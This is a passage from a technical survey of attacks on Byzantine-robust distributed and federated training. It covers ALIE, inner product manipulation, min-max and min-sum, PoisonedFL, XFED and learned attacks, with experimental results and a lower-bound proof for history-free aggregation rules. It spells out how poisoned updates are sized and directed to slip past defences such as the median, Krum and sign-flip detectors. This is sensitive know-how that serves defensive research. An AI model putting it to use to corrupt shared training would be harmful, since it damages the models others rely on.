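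A model that starts at the minimum first moves away by about ηb per step, and its distance from the minimum levels off after roughly 1/(ημ) steps. Halving η halves each shift but doubles the number of steps over which the shifts accumulate, so the model ends up in the same place.

A smaller learning rate does reduce the effect of noise. If the noise in the server's gradient has standard deviation s, the expected loss in the long run is

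$$\mathbb{E}f = \frac{b^2}{2\mu} + \frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta\mu)}$$

For the 50 workers above, with σ = 1, the bias is b = 0.24 and the noise variance is s² = 0.02:

| Curvature μ | Learning rate η | Loss from the shift | Loss from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 0.00005 |

The harm is greatest where the loss is flattest, because the parameter drifts further before the gradient becomes strong enough to stop it. The lower bound Karimireddy and colleagues proved for rules without memory also grows like 1/μ. Larger batches help, because the added loss from ALIE's shift is proportional to σ².

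The same error appears for many other losses. *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) studies smooth losses for which ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f*), where f* is the lowest possible loss. Some non-convex losses meet this condition. If the bias has length at most ζ, the paper's bound on the final error contains the term ζ²/(2μ), which matches the error in the quadratic example and does not depend on the learning rate. *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (2023) derives a similar "uncontrollable" term under more general assumptions about the bias.

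For general smooth losses, Ajalloeian and Stich proved only that the average squared gradient falls to the order of ζ², and they gave an example in which it falls no further. Where the loss has no curvature, a bias can make training diverge. In one of their examples, the loss has a constant slope of 1 to the right of a bowl-shaped region, and the bias is 2 in the opposite direction. A model that starts on this slope moves away from the minimum forever, at any learning rate.

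They also found that a bias does not prevent convergence if it always stays below a fixed fraction of the gradient. Such a bias disappears as the gradient does. The weakened gradients in the fire-detection experiment produced this kind of bias, which helps explain why they did so little harm. ALIE's shift instead depends on the gradient noise, which usually persists at the minimum.

### Why many parameters help the attacker

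Baruch and colleagues describe their method as "consistently applying small changes to many parameters". The number of parameters matters as well as the consistency, because a shift of zσ in each of d coordinates has length zσ√d. An honest worker's noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, so its message lies about σ√d from the true gradient. In a model with a million parameters, a shift with z = 0.3 has length 300σ, while an honest message is typically 1,000σ from the true gradient.

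A rule that filters out distant messages, such as Krum, therefore has no basis for rejecting the malicious one, as *Secure-CHG* (2026) also points out.

The earlier attack by El Mhamdi and colleagues used the same √d margin to alter a single coordinate, a change that Bulyan can catch. ALIE spreads the change evenly across coordinates, so none of them looks unusual.

The harm still adds up across coordinates. Suppose the loss is a sum of a million separate quadratics, each with μ = 1, and σ is only 0.001. The attack in the averaging example then adds a negligible amount to the loss in each coordinate, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, but about 0.03 in total.

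High dimension can also help the server detect the attack. If the noise were independent across a million coordinates, honest workers' distances from the mean would vary by less than 0.1%, and a message only 300σ away would look suspiciously close. The attacker could correct this by adding noise with standard deviation σ√(1 − z²) to each coordinate, which brings the expected squared distance back to dσ². In real networks the noise is correlated across coordinates, so honest distances vary more and the test is weaker. A server that keeps records can also combine evidence from many coordinates, and may then need far fewer than the 280 steps calculated for one.

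### Evidence that the shifts line up

All of this assumes that the attacker's shifts point in nearly the same direction from one step to the next. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested this for ALIE. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with iid data and compared the attack's shift Δ_t at each step with the one before, using cosine similarity:

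$$\cos(\Delta_{t-1}, \Delta_t) = \frac{\langle \Delta_{t-1}, \Delta_t\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_{t-1}\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_t\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The paper averaged it over 6,250 steps for three values of the worker momentum parameter β. Each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, and β is the weight on past gradients, so with β = 0 each worker sends only its current gradient.

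| β | Average cosine similarity | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 20° |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 3° |

ALIE does not coordinate its shifts across steps, but they still align. Özfatura and colleagues attribute this to the honest workers' noise statistics, which change slowly during training. A coordinate that is noisy at one step is usually noisy at the next, so it receives a large shift both times.

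The fixed sign of the shift contributes too, because it keeps the cosine similarity of any two shifts at zero or above. Even if the standard deviations were redrawn at random at every step, the similarity would often be well above zero. The fixed sign also prevents the shift from slowly rotating, which comparing neighbouring steps could miss. If the shift turned 20° in a new random direction at each step, its similarity to the original direction would fall to about 0.05 after 50 steps.

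The values are higher under momentum partly because, with β = 0.9, each worker's message is nine tenths its previous message and one tenth a new gradient, so the spread between workers changes little from step to step. The higher values are not evidence that momentum makes ALIE more harmful, because momentum also reduces the spread that determines the size of the shift.

In a second experiment, Özfatura and colleagues tested directly whether the alignment matters. They ran the usual version of ALIE against trimmed mean, then a version that reversed the sign of the shift at every step. Both versions used the same formula for the size of the shift, so a rule that examined one step at a time should be no more likely to reject one than the other. The usual version disrupted training, but the model converged normally under the alternating version.

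The quadratic loss gives the same result. A bias that alternates between +b and −b makes the parameter oscillate around the minimum with amplitude ηb/(2 − ημ). With b = 0.24, μ = 1 and η = 0.1, the amplitude is about 0.013, whereas a constant bias displaces the parameter permanently by 0.24. Lowering the learning rate also shrinks the oscillation.

This is the clearest evidence that ALIE's strength comes from accumulation, although the comparison covers only one aggregation rule. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) provide supporting evidence in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*. They trained a model on MNIST with trimmed mean, adding one fake worker for every five honest ones, and recorded the share of coordinates in which the malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. One attack chose the most damaging message for each round separately. For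 roughly the first 1,000 rounds, about 10% of its signs flipped each round, and the model's error was high. Later the flipping rate rose above 40%, and the model recovered.

Other things also change as training proceeds, so this pattern is weaker evidence than the alternating-sign experiment, which changed only the sign. Xie, Fang and Gong place ALIE among the attacks that cancel themselves out, because it builds each round's message independently. But they measured flipping in two other attacks, not ALIE, and the cosine similarities for ALIE contradict their description. An attack can build each round's message independently and still push in a consistent direction if the quantities it uses change slowly enough.

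## Attacks that choose the direction of the shift

ALIE shifts every coordinate in the same direction, with larger shifts where the honest gradients are noisier. It does not account for which direction increases the loss, so part of the shift may do little harm. Later attacks choose the direction as well as the size. Most shift against the gradient, but one picks a random direction and keeps it for the whole run.

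### Reversing the gradient

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, introduced inner product manipulation (IPM). At each step an omniscient attacker computes the honest workers' mean gradient ḡ, and every Byzantine worker sends a negative multiple of it:

$$u = -\varepsilon\,\bar g, \qquad \varepsilon > 0$$

The attack takes its name from the inner product that determines whether a step helps. When the server updates the model with its output ĝ and a small learning rate η,

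$$f(x - \eta \hat g) \approx f(x) - \eta\,\langle \nabla f(x), \hat g\rangle$$

The loss therefore falls only if ĝ has a positive inner product with the true gradient. Most robust aggregation rules come with a different guarantee, a limit r on the distance between ĝ and the true gradient. That limit implies only

$$\langle \nabla f, \hat g\rangle \ge \lVert\nabla f\rVert\,(\lVert\nabla f\rVert - r)$$

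If the gradient has length 1 and r is 0.5, the inner product is at least 0.5 and the model improves. If the gradient shrinks to 0.1, the same r allows an inner product of −0.04, which is a step uphill. This is normal near a minimum, because r scales with the gradient noise, which usually persists as the gradient vanishes.

Like ALIE, IPM refutes no earlier theorem. Blanchard and colleagues had already made a positive inner product part of their definition of resilience, but the proofs require the noise to be small compared with the gradient. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, write this requirement as

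$$\kappa^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i - \nabla f\rVert^2 < \lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

where κ depends on the rule and on the numbers of honest and Byzantine workers. They proved that no rule can meet it at every point if honest workers add a fixed amount of random noise to their gradients, as a common method of protecting private data requires. When they relaxed the condition so that it had to hold only for gradients above some length, they could guarantee only that training reaches a gradient of about that length.

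### The median and Krum under IPM

In a small example from Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the server takes the median of all five values, which is −0.1. This is an honest worker's value and is only 0.2 from the honest mean, but it has the opposite sign, so the parameter moves the wrong way.

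Their Theorem 1 generalises this to n = 2q + 1 workers, where honest workers have a majority of one. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate. According to the theorem, an attacker can make the inner product negative whenever

$$\max_k \lvert[\nabla f(x)]_k\rvert < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-q-1}}$$

In each coordinate, the attacker places all its values beyond the honest ones, on the side opposite the gradient. The median is then the most extreme honest value on that side. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, the threshold is 0.29σ.

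For normal noise, this condition is much stricter than necessary. The smallest of 13 normal values lies on average 1.67σ below their mean, so the attacker can reverse any coordinate whose gradient is below 1.67σ. For highly skewed noise, however, the theorem fails as stated. Suppose an honest gradient is 0 with probability 99% and 10 with probability 1%. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1, so the condition holds. But honest values are never negative, so the median can't be negative while the majority is honest. The proof takes an inequality that holds for the spread within a list of numbers and applies it to the spread of the distribution they come from.

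The threshold also depends heavily on the share of workers the attacker controls. If only 5 of the 25 workers are Byzantine, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values, which for normal noise is about 0.31σ below the mean.

Krum returns one whole message and ignores messages far from the others, so it needs a different version of the attack, with a small ε. In another example, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three Byzantine workers all send −0.1. Krum scores each value against its four nearest neighbours. Each Byzantine value has two copies at distance zero and scores 0.0244, which is lower than the best honest score, 0.0304 for the value 0. Krum therefore returns −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.22.

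The general theorem for Krum demands many workers. For n = 2q + 3 it requires

$$n - q > \frac{2(\varepsilon+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2} + 2$$

together with limits on how far apart the honest gradients lie. At ε = 1 that means more than 20 honest workers, and at ε = 0.1 more than 884. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the attack worked in practice with 14.

### IPM on CIFAR-10

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested IPM on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and iid data. Each worker used batches of 50 images to train a convolutional network, and the attack began only after training had made some progress. The attacker took over a new random set of workers at every step, 12 against the median and 11 against Krum, which are the most each rule can tolerate in theory. Redrawing the set makes records of individual workers nearly useless, since every worker behaves honestly about half the time.

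The median failed at ε = 10 and at ε = 0.1. It worked at ε = −10, when the Byzantine workers exaggerated the honest gradient instead of reversing it. At ε = 0, when they sent only zeros, training stalled. Twelve of the 25 values in each coordinate were then zero, so the median was zero whenever at least one honest value was positive and at least one was negative. With noisy gradients, that is true of almost every coordinate, so the server's output was almost exactly zero. This explanation is simpler than the one Xie, Koyejo and Gupta suggest, which is that the zeros increased the variance of the updates.

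Krum failed for small ε, and still failed at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. The distance calculation used for ALIE gives roughly this pattern. Let S again be the total variance of an honest gradient. A Byzantine message has ten copies of itself and needs only two honest neighbours, so its score is about 2(S + (1 + ε)²‖∇f‖²). An honest message that has only honest neighbours scores 24S. Krum therefore picks the Byzantine message as long as

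$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert < \sqrt{11\,S}$$

At ε = 0.1, this holds while the gradient is less than about three times as long as the noise. At ε = 10, the gradient must be less than 0.3 times as long as the noise.

IPM involves no planning across steps, but Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, cite it as an example of small perturbations that are correlated over time. This is fair as long as the gradient changes direction slowly. Whether the attack does lasting harm depends on how the aggregation rule responds. A plain average of the messages equals (1 − δ − δε)ḡ, so a small ε only slows training, and the bias vanishes along with the gradient. Against the median, a large ε pushes a coordinate uphill until its gradient reaches a fixed multiple of σ, which is 1.67σ for 12 Byzantine workers out of 25 and normal noise.

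### As far as a distance limit allows

An attacker may not know which rule the server uses. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, designed two attacks for this case, on the assumption that any robust rule rejects messages far from the honest ones. The attacker takes the mean ḡ of the honest gradients it knows, fixes a direction p, and sends

$$m = \bar g + \gamma p$$

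with the largest γ that satisfies a distance limit. In the min-max attack, m may be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert m - g_i\rVert \le \max_{i,j}\lVert g_i - g_j\rVert$$

The min-sum attack limits the sum of squared distances instead:

$$\sum_i \lVert m - g_i\rVert^2 \le \max_j \sum_i \lVert g_j - g_i\rVert^2$$

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr find γ by a search that repeatedly halves its step. For min-sum the search is unnecessary. The sum of squared distances from any point v to N honest gradients is N‖v − ḡ‖² plus a constant that doesn't depend on v, so the limit reduces to

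$$\lVert m - \bar g\rVert \le \max_j \lVert g_j - \bar g\rVert$$

The malicious message can lie as far from the mean as the most distant honest one.

The attacker chooses p from three directions: opposite to the mean gradient, opposite to its sign in each coordinate, or the negative of the vector of standard deviations. The third is ALIE's direction, with γ replacing z. For this direction, min-sum always gives a γ of at least 1, because the length of the standard-deviation vector is the root-mean-square distance of the honest gradients from their mean, and the most distant honest gradient is at least that far away. ALIE's formula gives a z below 0.5 when 10 of 50 workers are Byzantine.

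The experiments measured how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy when 20% of the workers were Byzantine. In the results below, the attacker knew neither the aggregation rule nor the honest gradients, and estimated ḡ from data on its own workers. For CIFAR-10, 50 workers trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, on iid data. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and each worker held one person's writing, so the data were not iid. Multi-Krum runs Krum repeatedly and averages the messages it selects.

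| Data and rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss from ALIE | Loss from min-max | Loss from min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (iid), trimmed mean | 67.7 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (iid), median | 65.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (iid), Krum | 53.5 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (iid), Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (iid), Bulyan | 66.9 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
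| FEMNIST (non-iid), trimmed mean | 86.7 | 14.4 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST (non-iid), median | 77.1 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 16.6 |
| FEMNIST (non-iid), Krum | 69.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| FEMNIST (non-iid), Multi-Krum | 86.6 | 10.2 | 79.5 | 61.4 |
| FEMNIST (non-iid), Bulyan | 86.1 | 20.5 | 18.7 | 30.4 |

On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used the standard-deviation direction, which worked best against every rule except Krum. The two new attacks therefore pushed in the same direction as ALIE on this dataset, and their advantage came from pushing further.

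Elsewhere the direction mattered a lot. On Purchase, an iid dataset of shopping records with 100 classes, opposing the mean gradient worked best. With Krum as the aggregation rule, ALIE raised accuracy by 17.7 points, while min-sum lowered it by 61.0 points to about 1%, the level of random guessing. On MNIST, in an attack tailored to Krum, opposing the mean gradient raised accuracy by 4.7 points, but opposing only its signs lowered it by 24.1 points. The attacker can find the best direction beforehand by running a small copy of the training on its own workers.

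Neither attack takes earlier or later steps into account. Shifts in the standard-deviation direction align over time for the same reasons as ALIE's, while shifts in the other two directions align only as well as successive gradients do.

A defence can also detect a shift shared by a fifth of the workers. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed one that finds the direction in which the messages vary most and removes those that lie furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, it reduced the largest drop in accuracy from 36.8 points under the best earlier rule to 6.1, even against an attack designed for it. On FEMNIST, accuracy under this defence still fell by 79.3 points when the attacker knew the honest gradients.

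### One random direction for the whole run

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong built on their measurements of sign flips, fixes its direction before training starts. The attacker draws a vector s whose coordinates are +1 or −1 at random and never changes it. Each Byzantine worker sends

$$u_t = \lambda_t\, v_t \odot s$$

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, v_t is a vector of non-negative magnitudes with length 1, and λ_t sets the overall size. The workers here send changes to the model, which the server adds.

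The direction of the shift is unrelated to the gradient, but the attack still works because moving a trained network far enough in a random direction reduces its accuracy to chance. Similarly, on the quadratic loss, a constant bias of a given size does the same harm in any direction.

The attacker sees only the models that the server sends out. To imitate the honest workers' magnitudes, it takes the last change in the global model, subtracts its own last message after scaling it to the same length, and uses the absolute values of what remains. The size is

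$$\lambda_t = c_t\,\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert$$

with c starting at 8. That sounds large, but a global update averages away most of the noise and can be much shorter than any single worker's message.

The attacker also measures its own success by counting the coordinates in which the model moved in the direction of s over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered the attack out, about half would agree by chance. The attack tests for significance at the 1% level, which in a model with a million parameters requires agreement in about 50.12% of them. If the count is below that threshold, the attacker multiplies c by 0.7, but keeps c at 0.5 or above.

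The experiments had 1,200 honest workers and 240 fake ones, a tenth of whom took part in each round. In the main comparison, only the Purchase data were spread evenly across the workers, which makes them effectively iid. On Purchase, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from 8.4% to 53.9% with trimmed mean, from 16.7% to 70.5% with the median, and from 11.1% to 73.6% with Multi-Krum. ALIE changed none of the three by more than one percentage point, although it had access to every honest update. Against trimmed mean, an older attack tailored to that rule raised the error rate to 70.0%, more than PoisonedFL did.

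On mildly non-iid CIFAR-10 data, PoisonedFL raised the error rate from about 35% to 90%, equivalent to random guessing, under all three rules. A separate test varied how unevenly the CIFAR-10 data were distributed. The older attacks were less effective when the data were iid than when they were not, but PoisonedFL still reduced the model to random guessing on iid data.

This is strong evidence that the attack works, but weaker evidence that the fixed direction is the reason, because PoisonedFL also differs from ALIE in the size and pattern of its messages. Against the median and trimmed mean, a version with a very large scaling factor did about as well as the adaptive one, so the attack did not need to look ordinary to get past those two defenses. It did need to look ordinary against Multi-Krum, which discards whole messages.

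A direction that never changes should be easy to spot over several rounds. Xie, Fang and Gong tested a detector that counts how often each worker's signs flip and treats workers with few flips as fake. It caught the original attack, but failed when the attacker flipped about 8% of its signs at random each round and gave those coordinates tiny values. An honest worker whose messages were mostly noise would flip about half its signs, so a worker that flips only 8% should still stand out. The failure may lie in how the detector groups workers, and other ways of using the same record of sign flips could do better.

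*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removed the need for the Byzantine workers to communicate. Each compromised device computes an honest update from its own data and adds a predefined perturbation, scaled according to the global models it has seen. Malware could carry the same instructions to every device. In experiments on six datasets, the attack got past eight defences and did more damage than six earlier attacks. One kind of defence, in which the server holds a small trusted dataset, helped, but Mouri and colleagues object that this breaks a basic principle of federated learning.

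### Attacks learned by simulation

The attacks above all follow a formula. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward for each step is the increase in the loss since the attacker's previous step:

$$r_\tau = f(x_{\tau+1}) - f(x_\tau)$$

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss. The program can therefore get a higher total reward by choosing a step that raises the loss only slightly now if it makes later steps more damaging.

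Learning an attack policy by trial and error on the real system would take far too long, so the attacker builds a simulator while the real training run is under way. The workers it controls behave honestly at first, while it reconstructs typical training examples from the changes in the global model. It then simulates the server and the honest workers on these examples, trains the policy in this simulation, and uses the policy for the rest of the real run.

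Li and colleagues' policy takes as input the last hidden layer of the model and the number of Byzantine workers taking part. It chooses the settings of a search for messages that raise the loss, because a policy that chose every coordinate of every message would be too large to train for a big network.

The attacker must know the aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of workers, the share selected in each round and the length of training, but it needs no access to honest workers' data. Li and colleagues report that the learned attack consistently outperformed existing ones, including under robust aggregation. It beat them even when the simulator used only the attacker's own data. They left defences with memory for later work, and suggested handling them by giving the program a record of past steps. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since proposed another learned attack in *A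 Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*.

### The attacks compared

Of these attacks, only PoisonedFL both fixes its direction for the whole run and checks whether the shifts are adding up. The others either rely on something that changes slowly or leave the direction to a learned policy.

| Attack | Direction | Size | Knowledge needed | Alignment over time |
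|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | Same sign in every coordinate, weighted by the noise | z standard deviations | Gradients of its own workers, if data are iid | High, because noise levels change slowly |
| IPM | Against the honest mean gradient | ε times that mean | Honest gradients; whether the rule calls for a large or small ε | As steady as the gradient |
| Min-max and min-sum | Best of three preset types | Largest within a distance limit | Honest gradients, or estimates from its own workers | Depends on the type chosen |
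| PoisonedFL | Random signs, fixed before training | Adjusted by its success over 50 rounds | Global models only | Built in |
| XFED | Predefined perturbation | Set from past global models | Each worker's own data and the global models | Depends on the perturbation |
| Learned attack of Li and colleagues | Chosen by a trained policy | Chosen by the same policy | Aggregation rule and training settings | Not imposed; the policy maximises the final loss |

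## Why rules without memory cannot succeed

The attacks above beat particular aggregation rules, so a better rule might still stop them all. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can do so completely if it ignores which worker sent which message in earlier steps. Their Theorem II applies to every permutation-invariant algorithm, meaning one whose output stays the same if the workers' messages are reshuffled separately in each step. For any such algorithm there is a training problem with iid data and a bowl-shaped loss of curvature μ on which, after T steps,

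$$\mathbb{E}f(x_T) - f^* \ge \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here f* is the lowest possible loss, and Ω omits a constant factor. The theorem holds only if there are enough workers for the number of steps, δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T).

The proof sets up two training problems with different solutions and an attack that makes the server's data identical in both.

### Honest spikes and fake spikes

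Both problems have a single parameter x. Let p be a small probability, to be chosen later.

In the honest-spikes problem, every worker is honest and the loss is μx²/2 − σ√p·x, with its minimum at x = σ√p/μ. A worker usually computes the gradient μx, but occasionally the gradient contains a large spike:

$$g = \begin{cases} \mu x - \sigma/\sqrt{p} & \text{with probability } p \\ \mu x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

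On average the spikes contribute p × σ/√p = σ√p, so the expected value of g is μx − σ√p, the true gradient. Its variance is σ²(1 − p), just under the permitted σ².

In the fake-spikes problem, the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. Honest workers always send the exact gradient μx, but a fraction δ of the workers is Byzantine. At each step, the attacker draws a number C from the distribution of the number of spikes in the honest-spikes problem. It then has C of its workers send μx − σ/√p, while the rest send μx.

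In both problems, the server receives C spikes and n − C copies of μx. The problems differ only in who sends the spikes, and a permutation-invariant algorithm cannot use that information. It therefore returns the same x for both problems, and x cannot be close to both minima.

### Checking the algebra

The attacker can fake at most δn spikes in a step, so the imitation breaks down if C ever exceeds δn. Karimireddy and colleagues set p = δ/6, which makes the average number of spikes δn/6. They then use a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a count of independent events can rise above its average. For any γ ≥ 2,

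$$\Pr[C > (1+\gamma)np] \le e^{-\gamma np/2}$$

Let γ be the larger of 2 and 2(1 + ln T)/(np). The right-hand side is then at most 1/(eT), so the chance of exceeding (1 + γ)np in any of the T steps is below one half.

The attacker also needs (1 + γ)np to be no more than δn. If γ = 2, it equals δn/2. Otherwise,

$$(1+\gamma)np = np + 2(1+\ln T) \le \frac{\delta n}{6} + \frac{\delta n}{2} = \frac{2\delta n}{3}$$

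where the inequality uses the condition δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T). The paper's appendix prints the conclusion as (1 + γ)np ≥ δn, which is the wrong way round. The proof needs ≤, and the algebra gives ≤, so the theorem stands.

Now let D = σ√p/μ be the distance between the two minima. If the algorithm returns x, its excess losses in the two problems add up to

$$\frac{\mu}{2}(x-D)^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}x^2 \ge \frac{\mu D^2}{4}$$

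with equality at the midpoint. The messages match throughout training with probability at least one half, so the two expected excess losses add up to at least μD²/8. At least one of them is therefore no smaller than

$$\frac{\mu D^2}{16} = \frac{p\,\sigma^2}{16\mu} = \frac{\delta\sigma^2}{96\mu}$$

### An example with 10,000 steps

If δ = 0.2 and σ = μ = 1, then p = 1/30, a spike has size 5.5, and the minima are at 0 and 0.183. For 10,000 steps the condition is δn ≥ 4(1 + 9.21) = 40.8, which requires at least 205 workers, 41 of them Byzantine.

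That is a cautious requirement, since a typical step with 205 workers has only about seven spikes. In this example, 50 workers are enough. If 10 of them are Byzantine, the binomial distribution gives a chance below 1% that any of the 10,000 steps requires more than ten spikes.

The guaranteed error is 0.2/96, or about 0.002. Common rules each do worse than this on one of the two problems. A plain average solves the honest-spikes problem, but in the fake-spikes problem it settles near 0.183, with an excess loss of 0.017. The median solves the fake-spikes problem because it ignores the spikes, but it also ignores them in the honest-spikes problem, where it has the same excess loss of 0.017. An algorithm that always returned the midpoint would have an excess loss of 0.004 in each problem.

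A server that counted each worker's spikes could easily tell the problems apart. If the spikes are honest, every worker has sent about ten after 300 steps. If they are fake and the Byzantine workers share them equally, a fifth of the workers have sent about 50 each and the others have sent none.

### The same argument in a single step

The one-step limit of order δρ² from earlier is Theorem III in the same paper, and its proof is similar. Honest messages equal ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise. With probability at least one half, there are few enough large values that the attacker could have faked them all while every honest worker sent 0. The honest means in the two cases differ by ρ√δ/2, so the squared difference is δρ²/4. The theorem as printed gives a minimum error of δρ², which is more than this proof establishes and is correct only in order of magnitude.

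Bareilles and colleagues proved that with q Byzantine workers out of n, no rule can have an error coefficient below q/(n − 2q), which gives the earlier figure of 0.125 for 5 out of 50. For the most favourable version of Multi-Krum, which averages n − q messages, they raised this lower bound to 4q/(n − 2q) when fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine.

A single error of this size would do little harm to a long training run. The attack in Theorem II does more harm because the attacker repeats the error with the same sign at every step. This repetition creates the constant bias from the earlier quadratic calculation, which is why the lasting error grows like 1/μ.

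### Which algorithms the theorem covers

Theorem II covers every history-free rule, including the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Shuffling the messages into random groups first, as bucketing does, doesn't help because the shuffle treats all workers alike.

The result also covers some algorithms with memory. A server can apply momentum to its own updates by keeping a running average of the aggregated gradients. Reshuffling the workers' messages leaves each aggregate unchanged, so it leaves the running average unchanged too. Centered clipping, a rule that Karimireddy and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also has memory because it starts from the server's previous output. It moves any message too far from that output closer to it, then averages the results. This rule is still permutation-invariant if workers send raw gradients. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with raw gradients, ALIE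 significantly reduced the accuracy of centered clipping, as it did for the other robust rules.

An algorithm can avoid the theorem's limit only by linking a worker's messages across steps. Worker momentum does this, as do methods that keep a record for each worker. Even these methods have no advantage if the attacker can take over a different set of workers at every step.

### Median-like rules can fail with no attacker

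The median fails on the honest-spikes problem even though no workers are Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same failure in real training. They made an imbalanced version of MNIST in which each digit class had half as many examples as the one before, so the two largest classes made up about 75% of the data. They shuffled the data and divided it among 16 honest workers, each using one image per step.

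Gradients from images of the same class resemble one another, and at most steps the majority of gradients came from the two largest classes. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median therefore learned those two classes and ignored the other eight. Their accuracy stopped at about 75% (the test set was imbalanced too). Trimmed mean and centered clipping avoided this limit because they used some of the rarer gradients.

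Adding more workers does not necessarily bring the median closer to the mean. In another of the paper's examples, the values follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, which has a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. The median of a million such values is still about 1.26.

Larger batches help because averages over many examples are less skewed. In the bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues trained on imbalanced MNIST data with 20 honest workers and found that the robust rules lost almost no accuracy when the data were iid: plain averaging reached 98.8%, the geometric median 98.6%, Krum 98.0% and the coordinate-wise median 97.7%. They noted that a larger batch easily overcomes the earlier failure on iid data.

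### How large the lasting error is

Karimireddy and colleagues write in places that algorithms without memory diverge, but Theorem II proves only that the loss stays a fixed amount above its minimum. That amount is finite for any one problem and becomes very large only for problems with very small μ. It is proportional to σ², so a batch ten times larger reduces it to a tenth.

The bound also depends on spiky noise. In the proof, the spikes become rarer and larger as δ falls, and gradients averaged over a large batch rarely behave like that. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) compares the smallest errors possible in one step. If the server knows only that the variance is at most σ², the error is of order σ√δ. If the noise is normally distributed, the error is of order σδ, which the median achieves in one dimension. The squared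 errors are of order δσ² and δ²σ², respectively.

An attacker can still exploit normally distributed noise. Diakonikolas and Kane describe how to add messages to two normal distributions, with means about δσ apart, so that the resulting mixtures are identical. Using these mixtures in place of the spikes gives a lasting error of order δ²σ²/μ. Milder noise therefore reduces but does not eliminate the error of algorithms without memory.

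The table compares the two kinds of noise for σ = μ = 1 and a very large number of workers. In that limit, p can be almost as large as δ and the messages almost always match, which raises the guaranteed error from δσ²/(96μ) to nearly δσ²/(8μ). The right-hand column gives the excess loss of the median when the noise is normal and all Byzantine values lie on one side.

| Byzantine share δ | Spiky noise, minimum for any algorithm covered | Normal noise, median |
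|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.00008 |

At δ = 0.2, the median's loss under normal noise is already larger than the loss the theorem guarantees under spiky noise, so the attacker has little need for spikes. But at δ = 0.01, spiky noise is about sixteen times worse than normal noise.

### Spectral filters

The median is far from the best rule in high dimensions. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that the errors of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians can both grow like √d, where d is the dimension, even when the noise is Gaussian. Spectral filters avoid this growth in theory, which makes them the strongest candidates among rules without memory.

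They exploit the fact that Byzantine workers have to pull together to move an average. Suppose a fraction δ of the messages lies at distance L from the honest mean, all in the same direction. The average moves by B = δL, and the variance of the messages along that direction rises by

$$\delta(1-\delta)L^2 = \frac{(1-\delta)B^2}{\delta}$$

If the server keeps the variance below Λ in every direction, then B² is at most δΛ/(1 − δ), regardless of the number of coordinates. To find the direction with the most variance, the server computes the covariance matrix of the messages. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives this direction, and the eigenvalue is the variance along it.

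*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced a filter of this kind. If no eigenvalue is suspiciously large, the filter returns the average. Otherwise, it removes messages that lie far out along the top eigenvector and checks again. Later versions remove each message with a probability proportional to its distance along that eigenvector, and stop when the largest eigenvalue falls below a threshold, typically about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance.

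Theorem II covers these filters too. In the fake-spikes problem, the variance of the messages is about σ², the amount a server must expect from honest workers. The filter therefore keeps every message and returns their plain average, which leads to the wrong minimum.

### When parameters far outnumber workers

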